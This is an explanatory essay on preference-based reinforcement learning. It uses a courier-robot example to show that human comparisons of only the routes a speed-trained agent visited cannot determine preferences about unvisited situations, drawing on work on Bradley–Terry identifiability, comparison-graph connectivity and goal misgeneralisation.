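# Preferences that human feedback misses when it covers only the states a trained agent visits

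## How preferences are learned from an agent's recorded behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a chatbot, from people's judgements of how it behaves. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that gives the agent points for what it does, and for many jobs nobody can write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A robot trained with a simple formula over its sensor readings will often earn points without doing what the person wanted. But most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, and preference learning uses that ability.

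According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups independently introduced the approach in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later and now covers other kinds of feedback as well as comparisons. It became widely known when OpenAI used the technique to train ChatGPT.

People can only judge behaviour they see. They often judge recordings of an agent trained for another purpose, whose habits and skills determine which situations appear. A good driver's dashcam footage contains hardly any skids, so someone rating hours of it can rarely express a preference about how to handle one.

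### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning breaks behaviour into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case, where the state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and physics determines the next temperature. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each action *a* in each state *s*.

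A trajectory, written τ, is the record of one run as a sequence of states and actions. Its probability is a product:

$$\Pr(\tau) = p(s_0) \times \big[\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\big] \times \big[\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\big] \times \cdots$$

Here *p*(*s*₀) is the probability of the starting state, and each later *p* is the probability of a move to a new state. Each step of the run adds one bracket. The environment sets these probabilities, and the agent's policy sets only the factors π. If any of those factors is zero, the whole product is zero. So if the policy never takes a certain action in a given state, no trajectory that includes that choice will occur, however many runs someone records.

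*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, defines a policy's visitation distribution as the probability that the policy π is in state *s* and takes action *a* at a given step. The policy that produced a dataset is the behaviour policy, and the support of the data is everything with a non-zero probability of appearing in it. Theorists sometimes assume for convenience that states can be drawn from any distribution, whether or not an agent could have reached them from the previous step. But recordings of a real agent are complete runs, so they contain only states the agent reached.

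The same terms apply to language models in a simpler form. Usually the state is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the run ends after that one action.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues built the pipeline that most later work follows. An agent plays a video game or controls a simulated robot. The software cuts one- to two-second clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or marks them as impossible to compare, in which case the software discards the pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour in a way that agrees with these choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent's policy to maximise the predicted reward.

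To fit such a model, one needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *R*(τ) be the sum of these rewards along a trajectory. (Many authors give later steps less weight. Christiano and colleagues do not, which amounts to assuming that the viewer is indifferent to when in the clip something happens.) The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, then gives the chance that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂:

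$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic curve. When the two totals are equal, the person chooses at random. A gap of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of being chosen, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference in Elo points used to estimate how likely one player is to beat another.

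The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted choice, so comparisons alone cannot determine the overall level of a reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero. Because people's choices are partly random, the proportion of times they choose each option shows how large the difference is as well as which total is higher.

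Fitting is a matter of maximum likelihood. Suppose people have judged *N* pairs, and in pair *i* they preferred τᵢ⁺ to τᵢ⁻. A reward model with adjustable parameters ψ gives the whole set of judgements the probability

$$L(\psi) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(R_\psi(\tau_i^{+}) - R_\psi(\tau_i^{-})\big)$$

and training adjusts ψ to make this as large as possible. In practice the software minimises the negative logarithm, −Σ log σ(*R*ψ(τᵢ⁺) − *R*ψ(τᵢ⁻)), which has the same solution and which programmers know as the cross-entropy loss. Each factor in the product refers to a pair that somebody compared. Behaviour that nobody compared has no factor of its own, and the model's score for it depends on how the network generalises from the rest.

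Christiano and colleagues refine the basic model by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, since people slip up even when the right choice is obvious. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. They also count a tie as half a vote for each clip. The core method has hardly changed since. *PrefO2O* (2026), which carries learned preferences over to new tasks, still sums rewards over a segment of behaviour, applies the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises the cross-entropy loss.

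This approach can work with very little human feedback. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. They also trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. However, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that engineers fit the reward model to predict choices between trajectories, then use it to train an agent. A model that predicts those choices well may still lead to a poor policy, because training favours behaviour with high predicted reward, including in states where the comparisons never tested the prediction.

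### The agent, the judge and the new policy

Discussions of "learning from human feedback" often fail to distinguish between the agent that produced the behaviour, the person who judged it and the policy that will use the result. The agent and the policy were easy to confuse in the 2017 experiments because the agent on the screen was also the agent in training. The judges were separate from the agent. Most were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and their choices reflected that task whatever the agent was doing.

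*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) separates recording behaviour, learning a reward and training a policy. In one demonstration, a simulated point-like robot had travelled between random places on a small grid. A person who wanted it to circle anticlockwise compared snippets of those journeys, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the answers. They then trained a new policy without running the robot again. The policy learned to orbit, although no recorded journey was an orbit. The random journeys did contain the pieces of one, which is a good reason to consider the states and actions in a dataset as well as its whole trajectories.

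The same researchers found that a trained policy's success can be weak evidence that it learned anyone's preferences. On several standard benchmarks, they replaced all the rewards in the data with zeros or a constant, and performance stayed about as good or improved, especially when the recordings came from an expert. Shin and colleagues explain that many algorithms that learn from fixed data come close to copying the behaviour policy that produced the data, so an expert's recordings yield an expert policy whether or not the rewards are useful.

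Language model training can split the roles further, and the judge need not be human. Lambert describes how the preference data for Olmo 3, an openly released language model, paired preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. The model trained on these pairs had written neither answer.

The behaviour policy determines which situations appear in a set of judgements, the judge determines which of them are preferred, and the new policy's behaviour determines which parts of the reward model matter. Even a judge with clear and sensible views on every situation is no help with one that the behaviour policy never reached, but this gap does no harm as long as the new policy avoids that situation too.

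### Offline and online feedback

Feedback is offline if people judge only a fixed set of recordings, and online if they keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes. In the 2017 pipeline, acting, judging and fitting the reward model happened in parallel, so people kept judging new clips as the agent improved.

Developers have good reason to work offline because running a half-trained robot to produce clips can be dangerous, and a simulator may not be faithful enough to replace it. Che lists healthcare and autonomous driving among the fields where trying out an unqualified policy is prohibitive. Recordings, however, often already exist. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a dataset without rewards and chooses which pairs of trajectories to show to a judge. It fits a reward model to the judge's answers, uses the model to label the whole dataset, and trains a policy on it.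 On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it gets strong results from as few as ten comparisons. It selects its comparisons well, but can only draw them from existing recordings.

The word "offline" can also describe how the policy learns. In offline reinforcement learning, the new policy trains only on recordings, without interacting with the environment. A developer could instead collect offline feedback and then train the new policy in a simulator, where it may reach states that no judge saw. Yang and colleagues note that even a policy trained only on recordings may visit states and actions in different proportions from the data, which can lead to large errors.

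Steier's (2026) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the contrast in terms of coverage, the degree to which the data contain what a given policy would do. An agent that learns online can build up coverage by exploring, whereas an offline learner is limited to the data the behaviour policy produced. Theorists express the shortfall as a number, the concentrability coefficient. Christiano and colleagues found that their Pong-playing agent sometimes fell into endless rallies when all its feedback came from the start of training. They concluded that feedback generally has to be collected throughout learning. Even with online feedback, however, the judges see only what the learner tries.

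Much practical work falls between the two. Lambert reports that Meta collected preference data for its Llama 2 language model in 14 stages. Language model developers also use the term "on-policy" loosely, for data from a recent version of the model they are training, whereas reinforcement learning researchers would require data from the current version.

### A courier robot with four routes

For example, a courier robot can carry parcels from a depot to a customer by the main road (A), a back street (B), a path across a playground (C) or a path along a canal (D). Its makers trained it for speed, so it never uses the two paths, which are slower. It takes the main road in 90% of runs and the back street in the other 10%.

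The user who will judge the runs does not care about speed. The user's true reward for a run is

$$R = 2 - \text{noise} - 0.1 \times \text{metres of playground crossed}$$

where noise measures the disturbance to people along the way.

| Route | Share of recorded runs | Noise | Metres of playground | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, main road | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, back street | 10% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
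| C, playground path | 0% | 0 | 70 | −5 |
| D, canal path | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The behaviour policy here is the speed-trained robot, and the judge is the user. A new policy will use the result. The makers intend to train it on the user's preferences, and it will be free to take any of the four routes.

Suppose the makers draw 1,000 random pairs from the recorded runs and ask the user to compare them. In about 810 pairs both runs took the main road, and in about 10 both took the back street. The user's true reward is the same for both runs in such a pair, so the answers are coin tosses. The remaining 180 or so set A against B. The gap in true reward is 1 − 0 = 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives

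$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} \approx 0.73$$

So the user picks the main road about 132 times and the back street about 48 times. From these counts, the makers can estimate the gap between the two routes as the logarithm of 132/48, which is 1.01, almost exactly the true gap.

The user's strongest views concern the other two routes. In side-by-side comparisons, the user would choose a run along the canal over one on the main road 73% of the time, and would reject a run across the playground in favour of one on the main road more than 99% of the time. The recordings include neither the user's favourite route nor the one the user would most want the robot to avoid, and the makers are about to train a policy that can take either. What can they learn about C and D from comparisons between A and B?

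## When comparisons determine a preference and when they cannot

What the makers can learn about routes C and D from comparisons between A and B depends on what they assume the four routes have in common. If they treat the routes as unrelated, they learn nothing about C or D. If they assume that the user judges every route by its noise and its metres of playground, the same comparisons imply that the user prefers the canal path to both recorded routes, although the robot has never used it. The playground path could still rank anywhere from best to worst.

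### Consistent rewards and blind spots

Suppose the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward *R*\*. A reward function *R* is consistent with the comparisons if it predicts the same choice probabilities as *R*\* for every pair of trajectories that might come up. The logistic curve always rises, so equal probabilities mean equal differences:

$$R(\tau) - R(\tau') = R^*(\tau) - R^*(\tau') \quad \text{for every pair } (\tau, \tau') \text{ that the judge might see}$$

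All rewards consistent with the comparisons assign the same likelihood to any given set of answers, so more answers about the same kinds of pair cannot favour one reward over another. *UBP2* (2026), which plans behaviour from learned preferences, calls a set of such rewards an equivalence class and treats its learned reward as a proxy from the same class as the true reward.

A blind spot is a set of behaviours that reward functions can rank differently while still agreeing with the human comparisons. Two trajectories form a blind spot if at least one such reward function ranks the first strictly above the second and at least one does not.

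Real datasets are finite, so the boundary between preferences that comparisons can determine and those they cannot is less sharp. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a chosen margin of the highest.

Not knowing the overall level of the reward is usually harmless, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that it can matter when runs vary in length. Adding one point to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them stays the same. But the extra point also gives a robot a reason to take longer, while subtracting a point per step would give it a reason to finish.

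### Chains of comparisons

Suppose first that the makers give each route its own score, unrelated to the others. They can draw a graph with a dot for each route and a line between any two that the user compares. The answers fix the difference in reward along each line, and these differences add up along a chain. If the user compares A with B and B with C, the makers can work out the difference between A and C without asking. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for data that record exactly how strong each preference is. On all trajectories linked by such chains, the fitted reward matches the true one up to a single constant. The result does not extend to trajectories outside the data.

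The classical source is a 1957 paper by Ford, which Hunter recounts in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (2004). If the items fall into two groups and nobody compares across them, there is "no basis for rating" an item in one group against an item in the other. Two chess clubs that never play each other could each have accurate ratings for their own members, but nobody could tell which club was stronger. *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) states that comparisons can determine the Bradley–Terry scores if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

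The courier's graph has one line, between A and B, with C and D on their own. So the makers cannot choose between these two rewards:

| Route | Reward 1 (true) | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, main road | 1 | 1 |
| B, back street | 0 | 0 |
| C, playground path | −5 | 2 |
| D, canal path | 2 | −5 |

Both predict that the user picks A over B 73% of the time. For the 1,000 answers in the example, both have a log-likelihood of

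$$132 \ln 0.731 + 48 \ln 0.269 + 820 \ln 0.5 \approx -672.8$$

A policy trained on reward 1 takes the canal path, and a policy trained on reward 2 crosses the playground on every delivery. More comparisons of A with B, however many, would not distinguish between the two rewards.

A graph can also be connected but only weakly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a connectivity degree. For any two candidate rewards *f* and *g*, they calculate

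$$\frac{\text{average squared disagreement between } f \text{ and } g \text{ about the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the cases where the model will be tested}}$$

and the connectivity degree is the smallest value this ratio can take. If two rewards agree about every comparison but rank the test cases differently, it is zero. The smaller the degree, the weaker the guarantee on how accurately a fitted model recovers differences in reward.

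Pukdee and colleagues also calculated connectivity for real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four language-model datasets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to the test cases (0.00033 and 0.000085) and gave about 74% and 75% accuracy. A third, SHP, had a connectivity of 0.0015 and reached 78%, even though its models separated good answers from bad by smaller margins. UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82%, with a connectivity of 0.0009. Pukdee and colleagues attribute that to larger margins, though training and testing on the same dataset is also an advantage. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, but they show that developers can calculate connectivity before relying on a reward model.

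Some ways of collecting data weaken the graph of comparisons. Developers often generate several answers to a prompt and pair the best with another one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that the comparisons concentrate on fewer pairs as the number of answers grows. If the other answer is drawn independently, the graph approaches a star centred on the best answer. If it is the worst of a batch, the graph shrinks towards a single line joining the best and worst answers, and the data contain very little about the answers in between.

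### What shared features add

Reward models rarely give each behaviour its own score. They score features, so a judgement about one behaviour affects the predictions for others. Suppose the makers assume that

$$R = c + w_{\text{noise}} \times \text{noise} + w_{\text{play}} \times \text{metres of playground}$$

The constant *c* cancels in every comparison. A and B differ by one unit of noise and no playground, so the gap between them is −*w*noise. The makers' estimate of that gap, 1.01, gives a noise weight of about −1.01, and unlimited data would give exactly −1. With that value, the other two routes compare with the main road as follows:

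$$R(D) - R(A) = (-1)(0 - 1) = 1$$

$$R(C) - R(A) = (-1)(0 - 1) + 70\,w_{\text{play}} = 1 + 70\,w_{\text{play}}$$

The first line gives the true gap between the canal path and the main road, although nobody has watched a run along the canal. The second contains the playground weight, which no comparison of A with B can affect. Every value in this table fits the 1,000 answers equally well:

| Playground weight | Playground path minus main road | Rank of the playground path |
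|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (true) | −6 | last |
| −0.02 | −0.4 | third |
| 0 | 1 | tied for first with the canal path |
| 0.1 | 8 | first |

The fitting software still has to return a value for the playground weight. Engineers often add a small penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, which here sets the playground weight to zero, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The reward model then ranks the playground path as tied for best, and a policy trained on it has no incentive to avoid the children.

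The robot has never visited C or D, yet the makers can rank D and cannot rank C. They can learn a feature's weight only if their data vary in that feature. A hundred filmed runs along the canal would not help them learn the weight for playgrounds, because the canal path crosses none. But they could learn it from a route elsewhere that crossed ten metres of a different playground, without the robot ever taking route C. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) similarly proves that a second environment can rule out wrong weights that fit the first.

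Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, state the general rule in a study that infers how a user weighs up different qualities of a text. Let **d** be the difference in features between two compared items. Two sets of weights **w** and **w**′ predict identical choices exactly when

$$(\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}') \cdot \mathbf{d} = 0 \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{d} \text{ in the data}$$

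For the courier, every non-zero **d** contains one unit of noise and no playground component, so two sets of weights can fit the comparisons equally well and still differ by any amount on playgrounds. Shen and colleagues point out that extra comparisons may not add new directions. They also prove a result for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior belief about the weights and updates it: given the weights that the comparisons inform, its belief about the others is exactly what the prior implied. Any belief the learner has about playgrounds therefore comes from its makers' assumptions.

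According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to determine a linear reward with *p* features. The courier has two features, so comparisons among three routes could be enough. Routes A, B and C would work, but A, B and D would not.

This efficiency depends on the reward being linear in the right features. The recordings contain noise levels of 1 and 2, but the canal path has a level of 0. If the user found a completely silent robot alarming, the estimate for the canal would be wrong and no comparison of A with B would reveal the error. Leaving a feature out is worse. If the makers had not thought of playgrounds, their model would have no undetermined weight to reveal the omission, and it would rank the playground path joint best. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026)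 draws on recent work in which robots detect undetermined features from statistical patterns in the teaching data, but it assumes that someone has supplied a list of candidate features.

Language models depend on shared features even more, since almost every answer they write is new. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for a reward model to generalise to texts that nobody has judged. Two of these conditions are that a limited set of underlying features captures everything the judges respond to, and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

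### Features that move together

Even when a feature varies, comparisons may not reveal its weight if another feature always varies with it. Suppose the main road is 1 km long, the back street 2 km and the canal path 3 km, and the makers add length to their list of features. The back street is now both noisier and longer than the main road by one unit, so the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, which is −1. The canal path beats the main road by 1 point if the user minds only noise, but loses by 2 if the user minds only length. The makers could rank the canal path before they added length, but now they can't.

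An imperfect correlation between two qualities can also make preferences harder to learn. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a judge who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of answers in which the two scores were more or less correlated. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new answers with the same correlation, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on answers where the correlation was negative. They stress that this is a shortage of data and that the preferences remain identifiable. Even at 0.9, some answers separate the two qualities, and enough of them would determine the weights, which no amount of data could do if the correlation were perfect.

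Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with the trolley problem in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A train is heading down one track, and the driver can divert it to another. A consequentialist wants to minimise the number of people hurt. A deontologist, in this illustration, refuses to divert the train into anyone. If the other track is empty, both would divert the train. If the current track is empty, or has fewer people on it than the other, both would stay on course. If only these situations are common in training, someone could label thousands of them and both rules would fit every label. The rules conflict only when there are more people on the current track but still some on the other.

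The user in that illustration rates situations one at a time, so the problem can also arise without comparisons. ReQueST, the method Reddy and colleagues propose, generates the rare cases in which candidate rewards disagree.

### Preferences too strong to measure

Some ambiguity remains even when people have compared the right things. Suppose the makers do send the robot across the playground and ask the user to compare that run with one on the main road. The true gap is 6 points, so the user picks the main road with probability σ(6) = 0.9975. Over 100 such comparisons, the user has a 78% chance of picking it every time. If that happens, the makers know which route the user prefers but have little idea by how much. Hunter explains that when one side wins every comparison, the likelihood has no maximum, because a larger gap always fits the data slightly better.

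This is called saturation. The logistic curve is almost flat at its ends, so very different gaps predict nearly the same answers. More labels of the same kind help with saturation, though slowly, but they don't help with a blind spot. Estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons of those two routes, while estimating the gap between A and C equally precisely takes about 40,000. If people also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a gap of 6 predicts that the user picks the main road 94.8% of the time and a gap of 12 predicts 95.0%.

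The size of the gap matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a closed gate on the canal path forces the robot across the playground in 10% of runs, and each of those runs is as bad as route C. With a gap of 6, the canal path is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5) = 1.3 on average, which beats the main road's 1. With a gap of 12, a playground run is worth −11, so the canal path's average falls to 0.7 and the robot should take the main road.

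An error of about one percentage point in a learned strong preference can also greatly change a model's prediction about two items that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers item *i* to item *k* 99% of the time and *k* to *j* 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that person should prefer *i* to *j* about 67% of the time. If a model learns 99.99% for *i* over *k*, its prediction for *i* over *j* rises to 99.5%, while if it learns 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%.

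Random mistakes by the judge are useful. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, because a judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of the options. The result depends on the noise having exactly this form, and human error may not have it.

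### Problems that look like blind spots

Several other faults can produce a bad policy from human judgements, and they need different remedies. Each has a simple test:

| Problem | Courier example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | The answers fit a user who hates playground crossings and one who does not mind them | Do two consistent rewards rank the behaviours differently? |
| Label noise | The user sometimes picks the back street by mistake | Does the ranking settle when the user judges the same pairs many more times? |
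| Biased judge | The user favours whichever route looks familiar | Do the answers shift when the user reconsiders the same pairs carefully? |
| Hidden facts | The recordings have no sound, so the user cannot judge the noise | Do the answers change when the user learns the missing facts about the same runs? |
| Harmless transformation | Every route scores ten points too high | Do all consistent rewards lead to the same best policies? |
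| Goal misgeneralisation | The robot crosses the playground although the reward model gives that run a low score | Does the reward model already score the unwanted behaviour low? |

Wider coverage does little to correct a judge's bias, because the judge brings the same bias to the added pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who attend to some aspects of what they see and otherwise fall back on habit. It finds that, without further restrictions, reward, attention and habit can explain the same choices. If a single reward lies behind the choices, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Uneven attention generally makes the sum nonzero, so a nonzero sum is one warning sign. But a steady habit, such as a preference for familiar formats, keeps the sum at zero, and the Bradley–Terry model fits it perfectly and includes it in the estimated reward.

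Skalse and colleagues show that if people could compare every possible complete run in an environment, their comparisons would determine the reward except for two kinds of harmless change. The first, called potential shaping, adds a bonus for moving towards some state and takes it back for moving away. A courier robot might gain points for approaching the customer's door and lose them for retreating, but the bonus would add up to the same total on every complete route. The second changes the reward for situations that no policy could ever reach. For example, if the playground gates were permanently locked, the weight on playgrounds would not matter.

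That theorem assumes comparisons among all possible runs, but the courier's recordings contain only two of the four routes, and the robot could take the playground path tomorrow. A situation that the behaviour policy never visited can look the same in the data as an unreachable one, but only the unreachable one is safe to ignore, and only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the consequences of actions change, and the reward can depend on where an action leads, a reward that fitted perfectly before may be arbitrary wherever the consequences have changed.

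In goal misgeneralisation, a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Suppose the makers determine the user's reward exactly and train the robot in a town where the quietest route always follows water. The robot may learn to follow water. In a port, it would then drive along a crowded quay, even though the reward model would score that run low. More comparisons would not correct this, but training the robot in towns with noisy waterfronts might.

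## What an agent trained for another goal reveals and hides

The features that vary in recordings of an agent depend on its goal and skill. When people judge a skilled agent, their judgements show how they rank the things it still does and other behaviour with the same features. These judgements tend to miss preferences about hazards the agent avoids for its own reasons, recovery from mistakes it no longer makes, options that score low on its goal, trade-offs it never faces and conditions it always meets.

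### Preferences that tend to go missing

The courier keeps off the playground because crossing it is slow, so the user never gets a chance to object. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) built a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, and had software infer a reward from 10,000 runs by an expert agent, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The inferred reward was high at the goal but about the same in unsafe cells as in neighbouring ones, and a policy trained on it had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The expert's own chance was 24.6%, so the 10,000 runs must have been selected from its successes. That selection hid the hazard at least as much as the expert's skill did. Zhou and Li solved the problem by specifying which cells were unsafe and limiting the chance of entering one. With a limit of 20%, the new policy's chance fell to 19.0%.

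Skilled agents also stop making the mistakes they would need to recover from. Early in training, the courier might have clipped kerbs and tipped over, and the user would have had a view on whether it should wait for help or drag itself out of the way. If it now tips over once in 10,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that 1,000 random pairs include no such run, and almost no chance that any pair shows two different recoveries. But a new policy on an unfamiliar route may tip over much more often.

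The user would prize the canal path, but it ranks low under the agent's goal. Its absence causes no visible problem in the recordings, so nobody has a reason to look for it, and the user gets 1 point from every delivery instead of 2.

An agent trained for another goal may also never face a trade-off that matters to the user. Suppose a self-driving car learned to give its passengers a smooth ride, and practised on wide roads where it could pass cyclists at a safe distance without braking. It would never have to choose between a cyclist's safety and a passenger's comfort, so nobody could learn from recordings of its driving how much discomfort the passenger would accept to keep a cyclist safe.

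Recordings that contain trade-offs can still produce a poor policy if the recorded agents made those trade-offs differently from how the user would. In *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used recordings of simulated robots that had balanced two objectives in many different ways. They trained a separate policy for each objective alone. When both policies learned from all the recordings, they achieved very similar results, and both did worse than the recorded agents. The learning algorithm partly copies recorded behaviour, including runs that served the other objective. The researchers knew the rewards for both objectives, so the problem came from this copying and not from missing information about preferences.

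Finally, some conditions hold in every run. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. They note that people easily forget to specify such rules because a human helper would take them for granted. If the robot never breaks a plate, comparisons of its runs cannot show how much the user minds breakages.

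### Does skill hide preferences?

The argument that skill hides preferences has three premises:

1. As an agent becomes more skilled at its goal, it visits a narrower range of situations.
2. People's judgements cover only the situations it visits.
3. Nothing links people's preferences about unvisited situations to their preferences about visited ones.

If all three are true, the judgements contain no information about unvisited situations, however many of them people provide.

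As an agent gets better at pursuing its goal, its behaviour narrows only if the goal is narrow. An agent trained to explore reaches more places as it improves. Even with a narrow goal, the data covers more states when the agent sometimes moves at random, starts from different places, or is recorded throughout training. In Zhou and Li's grid, the agent had a 20% chance of moving at random at each step, which helps explain why even the expert would sometimes enter unsafe cells. With a different starting point, such as the far side of the playground, a courier might find the playground path fastest. A half-trained agent makes wrong turns, so a dataset that keeps its whole training history covers more states than recordings of the finished agent.

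Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested whether an agent's training history on one task is varied enough to train policies for other tasks. Their framework, ExORL, takes recordings of a simulated robot, labels every step with the reward for a chosen task, and trains a new policy on the labeled data. They compared the training history of an agent that was learning to stand with recordings of an agent that explored without a task. The standing agent's data worked well for standing but poorly for walking, running and flipping. Averaged over the four tasks, policies trained on the exploratory data did 106% better.

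Yarats and colleagues also tried rewarding an agent for exploration on top of its own task. This helped data from a standing agent transfer to walking, but it worked less well for transfer from running forwards to running backwards. They suggest that this is because a robot has to stand before it can walk, whereas running forwards and running backwards involve very different states.

A modest amount of exploration can be enough. When a quarter of the one million recorded steps came from exploration, a standard algorithm did nearly as well on the new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone. Algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour benefited much less. Exploration methods can also explore the wrong places. For a simulated arm that had to reach a target, random movements produced better data than any of these methods, which sent the arm to useless positions outside its workspace.

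*The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), published at about the same time, also proposes collecting data once and reusing it for several later tasks. Its agents explore out of curiosity, seeking out states they cannot yet predict. Lin and colleagues later studied a smaller change of goal. They collected data from agents that each had one fixed balance of objectives, and policies trained on that data performed well for other balances.

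In ExORL, the software computed the correct reward for every recorded step, so poor coverage could harm only the policy. When the reward is learned from human comparisons, poor coverage can distort the reward too. In one experiment, training the data-collecting agent further made the learned reward worse.

The second premise, that judgements cover only visited situations, is true when people only compare recordings. It no longer holds if someone asks them about imagined situations, as the ReQueST method does. People watching recordings may also react to what nearly happened. For example, a user who sees the robot stop just short of a child may rate the run lower because the robot could have hit the child.

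The weakest premise is that nothing links visited and unvisited situations. Noise level is a feature of both the canal path and the recorded roads, so comparisons between the roads can be used to rank the path. Shared features help less with conditions the agent always satisfies, because the relevant features never vary across the situations it visits, or with recovery, which may involve features that appear nowhere else.

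People may also judge an action by where it leads. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe a model in which people score each action by its advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward still available from state *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the highest total available if the agent first takes action *a*. If actions have predictable results and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the advantages in a clip add up to

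$$R(\text{clip}) + V^*(\text{last state}) - V^*(\text{first state})$$

A clip that ends at a one-way gate into the playground can therefore get a low score even though it shows no crossing. But this effect disappears if people compare complete runs from the same depot. Nothing remains to be gained at the end of either run, and both start from a state with the same value, so the gap between the main road and the back street is still 1.

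Judges usually see a narrower range of situations when the agent is more skilled. But a preference about situations the agent never visits stays hidden only if no feature or foreseeable consequence connects it to something the judges saw.

### People's labels and the agent's choices

People's labels reflect what they want, whatever the agent's goal. Some methods infer preferences from the agent's own choices instead of labels. Zhou and Li's software did this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. This technique can reveal what the user wants only if the agent shares the user's preferences.

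The courier was trained for another goal, so anyone who took its avoidance of the playground and canal paths as a guide to human preferences would be right about the playground by luck and wrong about the canal.

### Inferring rules from safe demonstrations

An agent's choices are better evidence if it is known to follow the user's rules while pursuing some other goal. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator's behaviour is safe and close to optimal, and that the learner knows the demonstrator's costs and how the system moves. If the demonstrator took the path ξ\* and was behaving optimally, every path in the following set must break an unknown rule:

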